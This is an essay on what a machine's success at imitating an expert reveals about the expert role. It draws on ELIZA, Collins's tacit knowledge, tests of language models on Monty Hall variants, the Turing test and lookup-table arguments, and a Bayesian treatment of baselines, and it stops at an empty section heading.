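# What a model's success at imitating an expert role reveals about the role itself

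## What happens when a machine passes for an expert

ELIZA was a computer program that held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote it in the mid-1960s, and historians usually call it the first chatbot. It is also an early case of a machine passing for an expert, since some users were very hard to convince that no human was answering. When a machine succeeds in this way, either it has the expert's ability or the job, as people tested it, never needed that ability. For most machines it is hard to tell which explanation is right, but for ELIZA it is easy because Weizenbaum explained the program's rules in *ELIZA* (1966), and anyone can follow them with a pencil.

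### How the DOCTOR script worked

ELIZA was a general program for taking sentences apart and putting them back together. A separate file, the script, specified what to look for and what to print. The most famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist using Carl Rogers's method, which keeps patients talking largely by repeating their own words back to them. The full script takes up less than two journal pages in the appendix to Weizenbaum's *ELIZA*.

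A typical entry starts with a keyword, such as I, MY or EVERYBODY, followed by a list of patterns that cut the typed sentence into numbered pieces. Each pattern has its own list of reassembly rules, which are stock phrases with a slot for one of the pieces.

In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, the user at one point types "It's true. I am unhappy." The script deals with this as follows.

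1. The program reads from left to right. It reaches the full stop without meeting a keyword, so it discards "It's true" and carries on with "I am unhappy".
2. I is a keyword. The script also orders two swaps, I to YOU and AM to ARE, which leaves YOU ARE UNHAPPY.
3. The program tries the patterns under I in order. The first needs YOU followed by WANT or NEED, and fails. The next is (0 YOU ARE 0 (SAD UNHAPPY DEPRESSED SICK) 0). Each 0 stands for any number of words, including none, and the inner bracket stands for any one of the four words inside it. The sentence fits, and UNHAPPY becomes piece number five.
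4. The pattern has four reassembly rules, which the program uses in rotation. The user's previous remark, about being depressed, used up the first ("I am sorry to hear you are 5"). The program therefore takes the second, "Do you think coming here will help you not to be 5", drops UNHAPPY into the slot and prints the result.

These steps don't depend on what unhappiness is. "I am not unhappy" fits the same pattern because the gap after ARE can hold NOT, so a contented user who typed it would get the same question.

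A few extra features make the output less mechanical. Keywords have ranks, so in "I know everybody laughed at me" the word EVERYBODY can outrank I, and the program asks who in particular the user is thinking of. When it finds no keyword, it prints a filler such as "Please go on" or returns to an earlier remark. It returns to one at the end of the published conversation, when the user types only "Bullies" and the program asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. The program produced this apparent clinical insight by putting a stock phrase before a sentence containing MY that it had stored a dozen remarks earlier. As Weizenbaum (1967) pointed out in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, every other reply in the conversation responds only to the remark just before it, so any other continuity a reader finds there comes from the reader.

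The program could converse. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) got an early version of the original code running again from a printout in Weizenbaum's papers, after writing a few missing functions themselves, and it carried on complete conversations. But Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, compared versions of the published conversation and found signs that it was tidied before publication, with changes to what the user types. The famous transcript is therefore best read as an example of the script performing better than usual.

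### What people made of it

Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because it is one of the few kinds of conversation in which one party can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Users who make the same assumption about the program supply the understanding that it lacks. Weizenbaum's instructions to first-time users also helped. He told them to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist, and on no account step out of the part. When they did step out of it, he found that the replies deteriorated remarkably quickly.

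Within those limits the effect was strong. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences to it she asked him to leave the room.

Some psychiatrists were even more enthusiastic. In a 1972 interview that Berry and Ciston quote, Weizenbaum recalled them as "instant converts" who kept urging him to develop ELIZA for psychiatric use, although a group at Massachusetts General Hospital was more cautious. Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who had advised Weizenbaum on earlier work, was developing his own therapy program. In *A computer method of psychotherapy*, Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966) imagined a computer system that could handle "several hundred patients an hour", with human therapists helping to design and run it.

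Weizenbaum took the opposite view. He had already written in 1966 that the crucial test of understanding is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they are told. Keeping a conversation going does not show that ability, and ELIZA discarded nearly everything its users typed. By his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he was more worried about people than about the program. He wrote, in a passage that Berry and Ciston reproduce, that very short exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a University of St Andrews lecture summary of the book, lists another reaction that shocked him, the belief that ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand ordinary language.

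"Delusional" is probably too strong a word for ELIZA's users. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that they made no abnormal mistake. People constantly have to assign meaning to incomplete talk, and they usually correct their errors when the errors start to matter. Shrager also argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA to study this habit, and that it became famous as a chatbot by accident. Whatever Weizenbaum intended, Shrager's account of the users fits the story about the boats better than delusion does.

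### Four readings of the same success

A therapist's role is everything that people rely on a therapist to do: work out what is wrong, choose a treatment, remember last month's session, notice when a patient is in danger, and answer for the result. ELIZA's users tested only a small part of this role, whether the replies could keep a willing person typing. The measured task is the part of a role that a study or an examination scores, and it is nearly always much smaller than the role.

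This gap does limited harm with human candidates. Someone who can pass a two-hour law exam can usually do much else that a lawyer needs to do, so a short exam is enough. In *Beyond the Turing Test* (Am I Stronger Yet?, 2023), the software engineer Steve Newman quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks on why the same shortcut misleads us about machines. People are good at guessing, from how a person does one task, what else that person can do. They are bad at guessing this about a program, because its competence may be far narrower than any human's.

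So when a machine matches the experts, there are four things that may have happened.

- The machine has the capability, meaning an ability that also produces good results on new and altered cases. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, had to find good moves in positions that no one had given it in advance.
- The role is shallow, meaning that a few surface features of the input are enough to do it to the accepted standard. A talk-show guest can hold forth on quantum mechanics with words that usually go together, because the audience knows no more than the guest does.
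- The role is deep, but the measured task is a shallow part of it. In 2011 a neural network beat the best human entrant in a contest at recognising traffic signs, by 99.45% to 99.22%, and recognising signs is a small part of driving.
- The role is deep, but many practitioners perform it in a shallow way. A student can hand in a passable economics essay by remembering which terms tend to appear together, without grasping the concepts.

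The talk-show guest and the student are adapted from *Better Babblers* (2017), by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias. After eighteen years of grading essays, Hanson thought that the median student mostly learns associations between words. When he set questions where the concepts led to one answer and familiar associations suggested another, most students usually got them wrong. This is a professor's impression, not a controlled study, but if he is right, a machine that writes essays as good as the median student's hasn't thereby shown that it has learned any economics.

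ELIZA's published script shows that the program did not understand anyone, but it does not settle which of the other three readings is right. Reflective listening may require little skill. It may require a great deal that a short session with a cooperative volunteer did not test. Or some therapists of the day may have been repeating stock phrases themselves. Weizenbaum never tried the program in a clinic, and a transcript cannot show whether a patient recovered. The psychiatrists who wanted to automate therapy on the strength of such conversations were, in effect, betting that much of their own work was shallow.

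### When there is no script to read

Developers train modern systems instead of giving them two pages of rules. A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word (or fragment of a word) is, given the text so far. It produces an answer by adding one of the likely candidates and repeating the computation. To train the model, developers run it over enormous quantities of human writing and adjust its internal numbers, often many billions of them, so that the word that actually came next becomes a little more probable each time. They then usually train it further on examples of good answers, such as doctors' replies to patients, and on scores for answers that the model itself produced.

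Training on human examples rewards a model for resembling them. If a few habits of phrasing are enough to match the doctors' replies, the model may learn little else, but if matching them takes medical knowledge, training pushes the model towards that knowledge. Predicting the next line of a correct proof may well require following the proof, so knowing that a language model "only predicts the next word" is not enough to determine which of these happened. Researchers can so far read only fragments of what the model's parameters do, so they cannot settle the question as Weizenbaum did with ELIZA, by printing the script.

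Most of the evidence therefore comes from performance. A benchmark, such as the one used in the traffic-sign contest, is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method that researchers use to compare many systems. Where a task has no answer key, as with essays or therapy sessions, researchers compare the machine's judgements with those of experts, relying mainly on two kinds of number.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1, where one set falls in exact step as the other rises, through 0, where there is no straight-line relation, to 1, where they rise in exact step. It does not measure whether the scores are the same. If one examiner always gives ten marks more than another, their scores correlate perfectly even though they never match.

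Measures of agreement between raters look at how often two judges reach the same verdict, and the better ones allow for luck. Suppose two examiners each pass 80% of candidates, and they give the same verdict on 84% of them. That sounds impressive. But two examiners who passed people at random at that rate would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of cases anyway. Cohen's kappa, a widely used measure, divides the agreement beyond luck by the most that was available beyond luck:

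(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A machine that scores 0.5 against either examiner agrees with that examiner as well as the other examiner does. This is an achievement of a kind, but correlation and kappa both measure resemblance to experts, and a high value on either is compatible with all four readings.

### Why it matters which reading is right

Suppose a hospital finds that judges cannot tell a chatbot's transcripts from those of its therapists. If the chatbot is as capable as the therapists, the hospital should raise its estimate of the chatbot and expect it to cope with the next unusual patient too. If therapy is a shallow role, the result reveals more about the profession than about the chatbot, because the therapists' long training must provide something other than skill at therapy. If only the transcript test was shallow, the result gives no reason to doubt the therapists, and the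 test needs to be improved. If the therapists themselves have slipped into stock phrases, the chatbot may be no worse than what patients get now, but both fall short of what patients need.

The hospital can credit the machine with too much understanding or too little. ELIZA's admirers made the first mistake. The second is to explain every success away. Weizenbaum observed that once people see how a program works, they move it from the shelf for intelligent things to the shelf for curios. That was fair for ELIZA, whose rules could be read, but it is harder to justify when there are no rules to read. When OpenAI's language model GPT-4 did well in biology examinations in 2023, Newman concluded in a post on *Am I Stronger Yet?* that shallow reasoning plus an enormous store of knowledge must be enough to pass. That may have been true of the examinations, but the model's score could not establish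 it, because a model that reasoned well about biology would also have passed.

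## What makes a task shallow

A shallow task needs only a few surface features of the input, not the knowledge that people think it takes. This definition leaves open what counts as a surface feature and how to find out whether a few are enough. Robin Hanson looks for the answer in statistics, and the sociologist Harry Collins looks for it in society. A group at Stanford has tried to measure something close to shallowness. Long multiplication and chess are good tests of all three approaches, because machines do both extremely well and neither is idle talk.

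### Words that usually go together

Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias treats writing as choosing the next word. A writer who knows only how common each word is has knowledge of the lowest order. One who also knows which words tend to follow which has knowledge of the next order, and so on. The same scheme applies to sentences and chapters, and to music or computer programs. A program can easily learn the low orders by counting, given a large enough collection of text. Somewhat higher orders require statistical models, and the next ones require machine learning and a great deal of data.

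Hanson calls talk that relies mostly on low-order correlations between words "babbling". He thinks most polite conversation and most inspirational lectures are babbling. It can be comforting or exciting, and it isn't meaningless. Other knowledge has a deep structure of concepts behind it. That structure produces very high-order correlations between words, which nobody could collect by counting.

Hanson's exam questions set concepts against familiar associations, so they can test which of the two a student has learned. He gives no examples, but one could ask whether coffee growers as a group would earn less if frost destroyed half the world's crop. They could earn more, because the price can more than double if people cut back only a little when coffee gets more expensive. A student who relies on association would say they earn less, because frost and destruction go with loss. A student who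 does well on ordinary questions and badly on this kind has probably learned the associations. The test works equally well on a machine, and nobody has to look inside it.

The theory behind the test is weaker than the test itself. In 4,837 × 2,619 = 12,668,103, the last digit is low-order knowledge, because 7 × 9 ends in 3 whatever the other digits are. But the 8 in the product depends on all eight digits of the two numbers, and changing any one of them by one changes it. By Hanson's measure, exact multiplication is far from shallow. Yet a child can do it with a memorised table and a rule for carrying, without knowing why the rule works. High-order patterns can therefore come from a routine procedure as well as from deep concepts.

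According to Hanson, either low-order correlations or enormous amounts of data are enough for some tasks, including many games with well-defined rules. Low-order correlations aren't enough to play chess well. Adding up the values of the pieces on the board (a queen is worth about nine pawns) is a low-order way to judge a position, and a program that did only this would take a defended pawn with its queen. Strong programs look many moves ahead, learn from huge numbers of games, or do both.

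Applying the theory to language models raises another problem. They take in thousands of words of context at a time, so choosing the next word doesn't confine them to low orders. Some of their output may still be babbling, but we need questions like the coffee one to find out.

### Saluting and greeting

Collins and Kusch (1999), in *The Shape of Actions*, instead classify actions by whether the right behaviour changes with the social situation. A salute is *mimeomorphic* because a soldier who repeats the movement has saluted again. A greeting is *polimorphic*. A hug may suit a brother but not a judge, and in the wrong setting it can come across as a joke, as hostile or as mad. On their view, machines can mimic mimeomorphic actions but not polimorphic ones, because only someone who has grown up in a society knows how polimorphic actions should vary.

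A single activity often includes both mimeomorphic and polimorphic actions. Edgar Whitley's review of the book, *Heard the one about the polimorphic action?* (Times Higher Education, 2000), gives cycling as an example. Balancing on a bicycle is mimeomorphic, and a mathematician can write formulas for it even though few cyclists could. Riding in traffic is polimorphic because the rider has to understand what other road users expect.

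Mimeomorphic actions can be difficult. In *Ways of going on*, Collins, De Vries and Bijker (1997) applied the distinction to medical work such as threading a catheter into the heart and implanting a pacemaker. They concluded that some mimeomorphic actions are too complex to mechanise, and that people shouldn't confuse this physical difficulty with the need for a social upbringing.

Multiplication clearly falls on the machine's side, since the right answer doesn't depend on the social setting. Neither does a good chess move, which depends only on the position. Playing chess with a six-year-old is different, because a grandfather has to judge when to lose. This distinction fits what machines have achieved better than Hanson's account does, but it doesn't define a shallow task. Chess has fixed rules, yet no one can play it well by relying on a few surface features.

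Polimorphic actions do not always resist imitation either. Conversation is among the most polimorphic actions, yet ELIZA managed a short one with a cooperative user. Today's language models can write one greeting for a bereaved colleague and another for a football team. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, holds that learning from the internet is not the same as socialisation, but he allows that models which understood speech and recognised objects well enough might one day acquire an equivalent.

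### How physicists ignore a paper

Collins's best example is of physicists deciding what not to read. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes how he sent a physics professor's paper to a small group of physicists who detect gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in spacetime. Their detectors send laser light down long vacuum tubes, and the paper argued that instruments of this kind couldn't pick up the waves. One physicist called it professionally done and added, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper," but they all ignored it.

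Their reasons included never having heard of the journal or the author, the author's thin record, a small circle of people citing one another, and something about the style. The paper was also a typical attack on relativity, a topic "past its sell-by date". Collins added that training directs physicists' attention to some places and away from others. He and Thorne regard almost all of this as tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it fully. Physicists pick it up by talking in small groups of specialists, and language models, which learn mostly from writing, don't take part in those conversations.

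"Almost all" seems too strong. A program can look up the journal, the author and the publication record. Collins and Thorne grant that someone could build an index of self-citation, but object that nobody would know where to set the threshold. However, a rough threshold is often good enough to reject rubbish.

The physics preprint server arXiv has automated part of this judgement. *Automating the Horae* (Reyes-Galindo, 2016) reports an interview in which Paul Ginsparg, the site's founder, said that its system immediately flags papers on topics that are long out of date. As a harder test, Collins, Ginsparg and Reyes-Galindo (2016) ran four papers through the filters. They concluded, in *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge*, that the filters are good at catching fringe topics but cannot fully acquire the discrimination that specialists have within their own field. The sample is tiny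 and the software is ten years old, but the result is what one would expect if dismissing an ordinary crank paper were shallow and judging a strange paper by a serious physicist were not. The physicists also mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein.

Newer evidence is hard to interpret. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of models to write up a fictitious discovery, a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling together. Only one or two models noticed that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that the event's frequency would be too low for the American detector LIGO to pick up. The LIGO problem may be something only specialists know from talking to each other, but the mass limit is a written fact, so models could have missed it simply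 because they didn't check the premise of the request, not because they lack access to physicists' conversations.

Tacit knowledge also tends to become explicit. Collins and Thorne describe an early gas laser that didn't work when scientists built it from the circuit diagram and put a heavy capacitor on the bench, where there was room. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its practice of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode. Scientists did not widely understand until later that the connecting lead had to be short to keep its inductance low. A manual could then state in one line what had previously required an apprenticeship. So experts' inability to state something yet is weak evidence that it is deep.

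### Monty Hall after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne also ran a test much like Hanson's exam questions. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the others. The contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to show a goat and lets the contestant switch to B. The contestant should switch, because A still has a 1/3 chance of hiding the car and B now has 2/3.

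In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass, and it still recommended switching. Later versions of ChatGPT got this right, so Collins and Thorne needed a twist that nobody had written about. In their version, the few survivors of an apocalypse agree to play the game with boxes instead of doors, and the model is asked whether the contestant should switch.

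In April 2025 they put this to 20 language models, and all 20 said to switch. They also collected 14 human replies, kept 10, and found that all 10 considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with A, which has a 2/3 chance of holding one. (One respondent asked to switch to C, the box already standing open with a goat in it, which is better still if the host allows it.)

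The comparison favours the people somewhat. Collins and Thorne first explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people, which hints that the new version must differ in some way that matters. They also discarded four replies, two of them for giving no reasons, and one of those two was just "yes", the answer every model gave. But even if all four count as failures, the people score 10 out of 14 and the models 0 out of 20, and a few hints don't easily explain that gap.

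GPT-4o made a similar mistake when the engineer Nikhil Anand asked it about a dead cat shut in a box with a radioactive isotope. It put the chance of finding the cat alive at 50%, as in Schrödinger's thought experiment, in which the cat starts out alive. Collins and Thorne call this overshadowing, where so much has been written about a standard problem that the model gives the standard answer and overlooks the details of the new one.

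Collins and Thorne conclude from these cases that models seem to get cleverer because people keep writing down solutions, which the models absorb or developers put in by hand. For this reason, they expected models to solve the apocalypse version within a year or two of its publication. But they argue that new problems will always arrive before anyone has written about them, and that models will fail again on those.

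That prediction can't settle the matter, because a model that had become better at reasoning would solve the puzzle too. Unpublished puzzles would be more informative, and Collins had already tried one. He kept the doors opaque but had the goats defecate on their way in. ChatGPT handled this perfectly, and Collins and Thorne admit that how it did so remains a puzzle. The internet probably held few discussions of this version. The simplest explanation is that the model had learned something more general than the answer to Fraser's question, for instance that a contestant may have other evidence about where the car is. Collins and Thorne concede that better designs and training also improve models, and that their explanation covers only one class of improvements. A panel from April 2025 can't show how large that class is, especially for the much stronger models released since.

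### Measuring what the criteria miss

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, approached the problem with far more data. They gathered 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements that people had made about them in the ordinary course of things, such as votes, acceptances, prizes and citations. From these they built 42 prediction tasks in seven fields, from mathematics to humour. In each task a model has to predict which texts people chose. They split the preference for a text X into four parts:

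P(X) = V(X) + A(X) + T(X) + ε(X)

V is what a program can check, and A is what people can add by stating criteria in words. T is shared preference that those criteria don't capture, and ε is noise and personal taste. If the question is whether a scientific paper will be well cited, reproducible experiments would belong to V, comparison with appropriate earlier methods to A, and elegant presentation to T.

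To estimate the parts, the team trained three predictors on the same human choices. The first used only the results of programs. The second also used a language model's scores for each text on written criteria, which software had proposed and refined over many rounds. The third, the full model, also used the text and could learn whatever helped predict the choices.

The team scored each predictor by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The articulated share is the part of the full model's advantage over a coin toss that programs and written criteria achieve without the text:

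articulated share = (AUC of programs and criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

For acceptance at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, this gives (0.668 − 0.5) / (0.777 − 0.5), or about 61%. In the comparison below, "prize" means selection for a spotlight or a talk.

| What the model predicts about a paper | AUC of programs and criteria | AUC of full model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|
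| Prize | 0.589 | 0.639 | 64% |
| Acceptance | 0.668 | 0.777 | 61% |
| Citations | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |

These are shares of what the full model could predict, not of the decisions themselves. The full model predicts prizes poorly, so 64% of its advantage is still a small advantage.

The line between the articulated share and the rest does not match the line between shallow and deep. One written criterion for mathematical answers is that every inference be warranted, which is easy to state but requires mathematics to apply. The programs come closer to surface features, since they include checks on things like length. For citations, they reach 0.695 without written criteria, about half of what the full model achieves.

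The unstated part of reviewers' judgement may be quite superficial. Spangher and colleagues listed 43 features that they considered irrelevant to a paper's quality, such as grammatical errors and a link to a code repository in the abstract. These features alone predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.690, better than the programs and stated criteria did. When the team adjusted the full model's scores to remove the influence of these features, its AUC fell to 0.654, slightly below that of the criteria. The adjustment is harsh because it also removes any real quality that correlates with the irrelevant features. Even after the adjustment, the full model predicted citations better than the criteria did, at 0.773 against 0.724. But for acceptance, a good part of what looked like reviewers' unspoken judgement could be a preference for superficial features such as correct grammar and a link to code.

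Spangher and colleagues say that the gap is not proven to be tacit knowledge, and they do not treat the question as resolved for acceptance in particular. The gap is whatever a trained model learned from the choices that the criteria did not capture. It remained when they tried more criteria, better wording and stronger judges, which rules out rival explanations but does not show what the gap is. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, and an expert's criteria might have done better. The gap tends to be wider where more people take part in each judgement, with a moderate correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. This hints in Collins's favour, because one would expect it if groups hold some knowledge collectively.

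The humour result surprised the researchers. Programs and stated criteria captured about 85% of what the full model could predict about votes on Reddit's joke forum, although telling a joke is one of Collins and Kusch's standard examples of a polimorphic action. The result is compatible with their view because the task left out the polimorphic part of the role. The hardest part of telling a joke is knowing whether the moment is right, and that question doesn't arise on a forum where everyone has come for jokes.

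What remains unstated also depends on who is trying to state it. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes using language models to study experts' decisions and put their tacit knowledge into words, so that novices can learn it. Language models may also have tacit knowledge of their own, in a different sense. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that they can acquire the kind defined by the philosopher Martin Davies, which consists of rules that a system nowhere spells out but that causally affect what it does. A model could have this kind of knowledge without ever spending time among physicists.

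### Easy, quick, common and worthless

A shallow task requires little knowledge, though people often use "shallow" to mean easy. Finding the one changed comma between two 500-page contracts takes no legal knowledge, only a comparison of characters, and most people would do it badly. Seeing that a starving survivor might want a goat is easy for almost anyone, but it draws on a lot of knowledge about food, petrol and what people want.

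How long a task takes doesn't determine whether it is shallow. A physicist may dismiss a crank paper in a minute because of years spent learning the field, but we can't tell from that speed whether a list of disreputable journals would have given the same verdict. The contracts could take a week, even though the task is shallow.

An ability can be common without being shallow. Nearly every adult can greet people properly, but Collins argues that learning to do so takes a lifetime in a society. People don't notice this training because everyone has had it.

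Shallow work can be very valuable. A nurse who checks that the name on a wristband matches the name on a bag of blood is comparing two strings of letters, but the check saves lives. If a machine can do it reliably, that is a good reason to let the machine do it, but it doesn't make the check less important.

### Shallow to what standard, and for whom

Whether any task is shallow depends first on the standard its result must meet. For a rough estimate of 4,837 × 2,619, it is enough to round each number to its leading digit, which gives 5,000 × 3,000, or 15 million, about 18% too high. That is accurate enough for an engineer checking for a misplaced decimal point, but a bank needs every digit to be correct.

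Whether a task is shallow depends just as much on the set of cases. A pupil who meets only numbers up to twelve can memorise the multiplication table and never learn to carry. The memorised answer "switch" is enough for the ordinary Monty Hall puzzle but fails when the doors are glass and the contestant can see the car. A chess player can recite much of the opening from a book until the opponent makes a move the book doesn't cover. An examiner who tests only the familiar cases will find the task shallow, and may be right about those cases.

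Whether a task is shallow also depends on the system doing it. A pocket calculator does long multiplication easily because engineers built in the rule for carrying. A network that learns only from examples of finished sums has to discover a similar rule or it will get the middle digits wrong. In chess, counting the pieces is nearly useless to a player who can't look ahead. But a program that examines millions of continuations and counts the pieces at the end of each will beat most casual players with the same crude measure, because the search has already identified which captures are safe.

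## What a successful imitation can and cannot prove

When a machine passes for an expert, people often hold three beliefs about it that cannot all be true. K stands for the disputed ability, such as a therapist's understanding of patients.

1. The role needs K.
2. The machine fills the role.
3. The machine lacks K.

The three claims can't all be true. ELIZA's script proves claim 3, so claim 1 or claim 2 must be false. The psychiatrists who wanted to automate therapy were in effect rejecting claim 1, while Weizenbaum rejected claim 2.

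The evidence for claim 1 usually comes from people. The profession teaches K, practitioners report using it, and untrained people do the work badly. But untrained people also lack practice, vocabulary and confidence, and one of those may explain why they do badly. Anyone who rejects claim 1 still has to explain why untrained people do badly at something that supposedly takes only a few surface features. Claim 1 may also be true of the role done well but false of the role as most practitioners perform it.

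Claim 2 rests on a test, and it is the easiest of the three claims to reject because every test leaves out some of the expert's duties. This objection is meaningful only if the critic names a missing duty and predicts that the machine will do it badly.

People usually defend claim 3 about a trained model by pointing to how developers trained it or to a silly mistake it made. Neither is enough, since predicting words can require knowledge and experts make silly mistakes too. Giving up claim 3 also brings a commitment, because anyone who credits the model with K is predicting that it will cope with cases unlike those in the test.

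### Ned Block's machine

No amount of good behaviour would be enough to refute claim 3. In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass and that nobody would call intelligent in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

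Block starts with every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour, a very large but finite number. A large team of programmers goes through them and keeps those that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The machine stores these conversations. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

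Block's machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type because its programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. According to Block, it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once, Black against one and White against the other. The man's moves are brilliant because he copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board.

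The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour-long conversation holds 100 of them. That makes 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that this doesn't matter, because his opponents claimed that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly, and a counterexample to a claim about what something is only has to be logically possible.

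This works as a reply about the concept, but people who test real machines want to know what they can infer from a pass. In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, Stuart Shieber (2006) concedes Block's logical point and then calculates how long a conversation a table could cover. He takes an estimate that the universe can hold about 10^120 bits of information and rounds it up to 10^200. Each extra bit of conversation doubles the table, so a table of that size can cover only about log₂(10^200), or roughly 670, bits. English carries about one bit per character, so that is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech at normal speed.

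A machine could still succeed by luck, so Shieber wants many conversations, drawn at random from all possible ones. If a machine can handle no more than half of them, the chance that it will handle over three quarters of a random 1,000 is about 1 in 10^27.

Hector Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, makes the same point with addition. A person who cannot add sits in a room with a book, receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return the totals. The book cannot list every answer, because it would need 10^200 entries. A pamphlet with a table of single-digit sums and instructions for carrying would be enough, and Levesque argues that anyone who memorises it has learned to add. If each list had only two numbers, a book of answers would need only 10^20 entries. That was about the limit of what anyone could store in 2009, and a person who used the book would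 not be adding. Whether correct answers are evidence of addition therefore depends on how many different questions the examiner might have asked.

These arguments rule out only pure memorisation. ELIZA works from a two-page script, not a giant table. Block had already suggested that a modest table combined with ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread things. Real judges also ask about the weather and people's jobs rather than choosing questions at random from everything sayable, so a stock of ready answers can handle many of their questions.

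Critics also disagree about what passing the Turing Test would prove once memorisation is ruled out. Some hold that nobody could explain how a compact program passed without supposing that it represents concepts and can reason. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) calls this reply extremely interesting but takes no position on whether compactness could make the difference between having a mind and lacking one. Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that even a lookup table must lack a mind. He argues that a computer could in principle generate the table from a working model of a mind, and that it would then be much less obvious that the table had lost whatever the model had.

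### Putting numbers on the inference

Even if behaviour can't prove K, it can make K more or less likely. Suppose that before any test we assign a probability of 0.3 to the measured task being shallow and 0.2 to the model having K. The model succeeds with probability 0.9 if the task is shallow, the model has K, or both, and with probability 0.05 otherwise.

The chance that at least one of the two conditions holds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. The overall chance of success is therefore

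0.44 × 0.9 + 0.56 × 0.05 = 0.424

By Bayes' rule, after a success the chance that the task is shallow is 0.3 × 0.9 / 0.424, or about 0.64, and the chance that the model has K is 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.424, or about 0.42. Both chances have roughly doubled, so people who already suspected the profession and people who already admired the model can both feel vindicated.

Now run a crude baseline, a very simple method that certainly lacks K, on the same task. It succeeds with probability 0.9 if the task is shallow and 0.05 if it isn't. The chance that model and baseline both succeed is the sum of three cases:

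- The task is shallow: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243
- The task is deep and the model has K: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0063
- The task is deep and the model lacks K: 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0014

The total is 0.2507. The model has K in a fifth of the first case and all of the second, which gives (0.0486 + 0.0063) / 0.2507, or about 0.22. The same method gives the figures for a baseline that fails.

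| What we have seen | Chance that the task is shallow | Chance that the model has K |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| The model succeeds | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| The model and the baseline both succeed | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| The model succeeds and the baseline fails | 0.16 | 0.72 |

When the baseline succeeds, the probability of K falls back almost exactly to where it started. Statisticians call this explaining away. The task's shallowness accounts for the model's success, so that success is no longer evidence for K. It isn't evidence against K either, because an expert can also pass a test that requires no expertise.

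The calculation depends on two independence assumptions. The first is that, before the test, whether the model has K is independent of whether the task is shallow. This may be false, because training on a shallow task is less likely to produce K. The second is that, once we know whether the task is shallow and whether the model has K, the model's result and the baseline's result are independent. This would fail if the same generous judge marked both.

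The 0.9 figure for the baseline matters too, because it assumes that its builder chose the right surface features. If the baseline would succeed at a shallow task only 45% of the time, its failure raises K to about 0.51 instead of 0.72. One failed baseline is modest evidence, and failures by several different baselines are stronger evidence.

### Why weak imitators are more informative

Let q be the chance, before the test, that the imitator has K. Its success multiplies the odds that the task is shallow by

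0.9 / (0.9q + 0.05(1 − q))

For a method that certainly lacks K, q is 0 and the factor is 18, which raises the chance that the task is shallow from 0.3 to about 0.89. For the model above, with q at 0.2, the factor is about 4. For an acknowledged expert, q is 1 and the factor is 1, so we learn nothing about the task. The weaker the successful imitator, the more we learn about the task from its success, so as language models become more capable, their successes become weaker evidence that a task is shallow.

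The rule concerns what a task requires, and people may use more than that. Suppose a formula that uses two measurements agrees with a radiologist about nearly every scan. The radiologist may still be reading the whole image and reaching the same conclusions in a different way, and the two may disagree when a scan shows something rare. Harry Collins argues in *The New Orthodoxy* (2008) that examining a farm tractor may teach us something about pulling, but not how people pull, since people don't have diesel engines. Researchers have to test the experts themselves to find out whether they use K.

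### The sociologist who passed as a physicist

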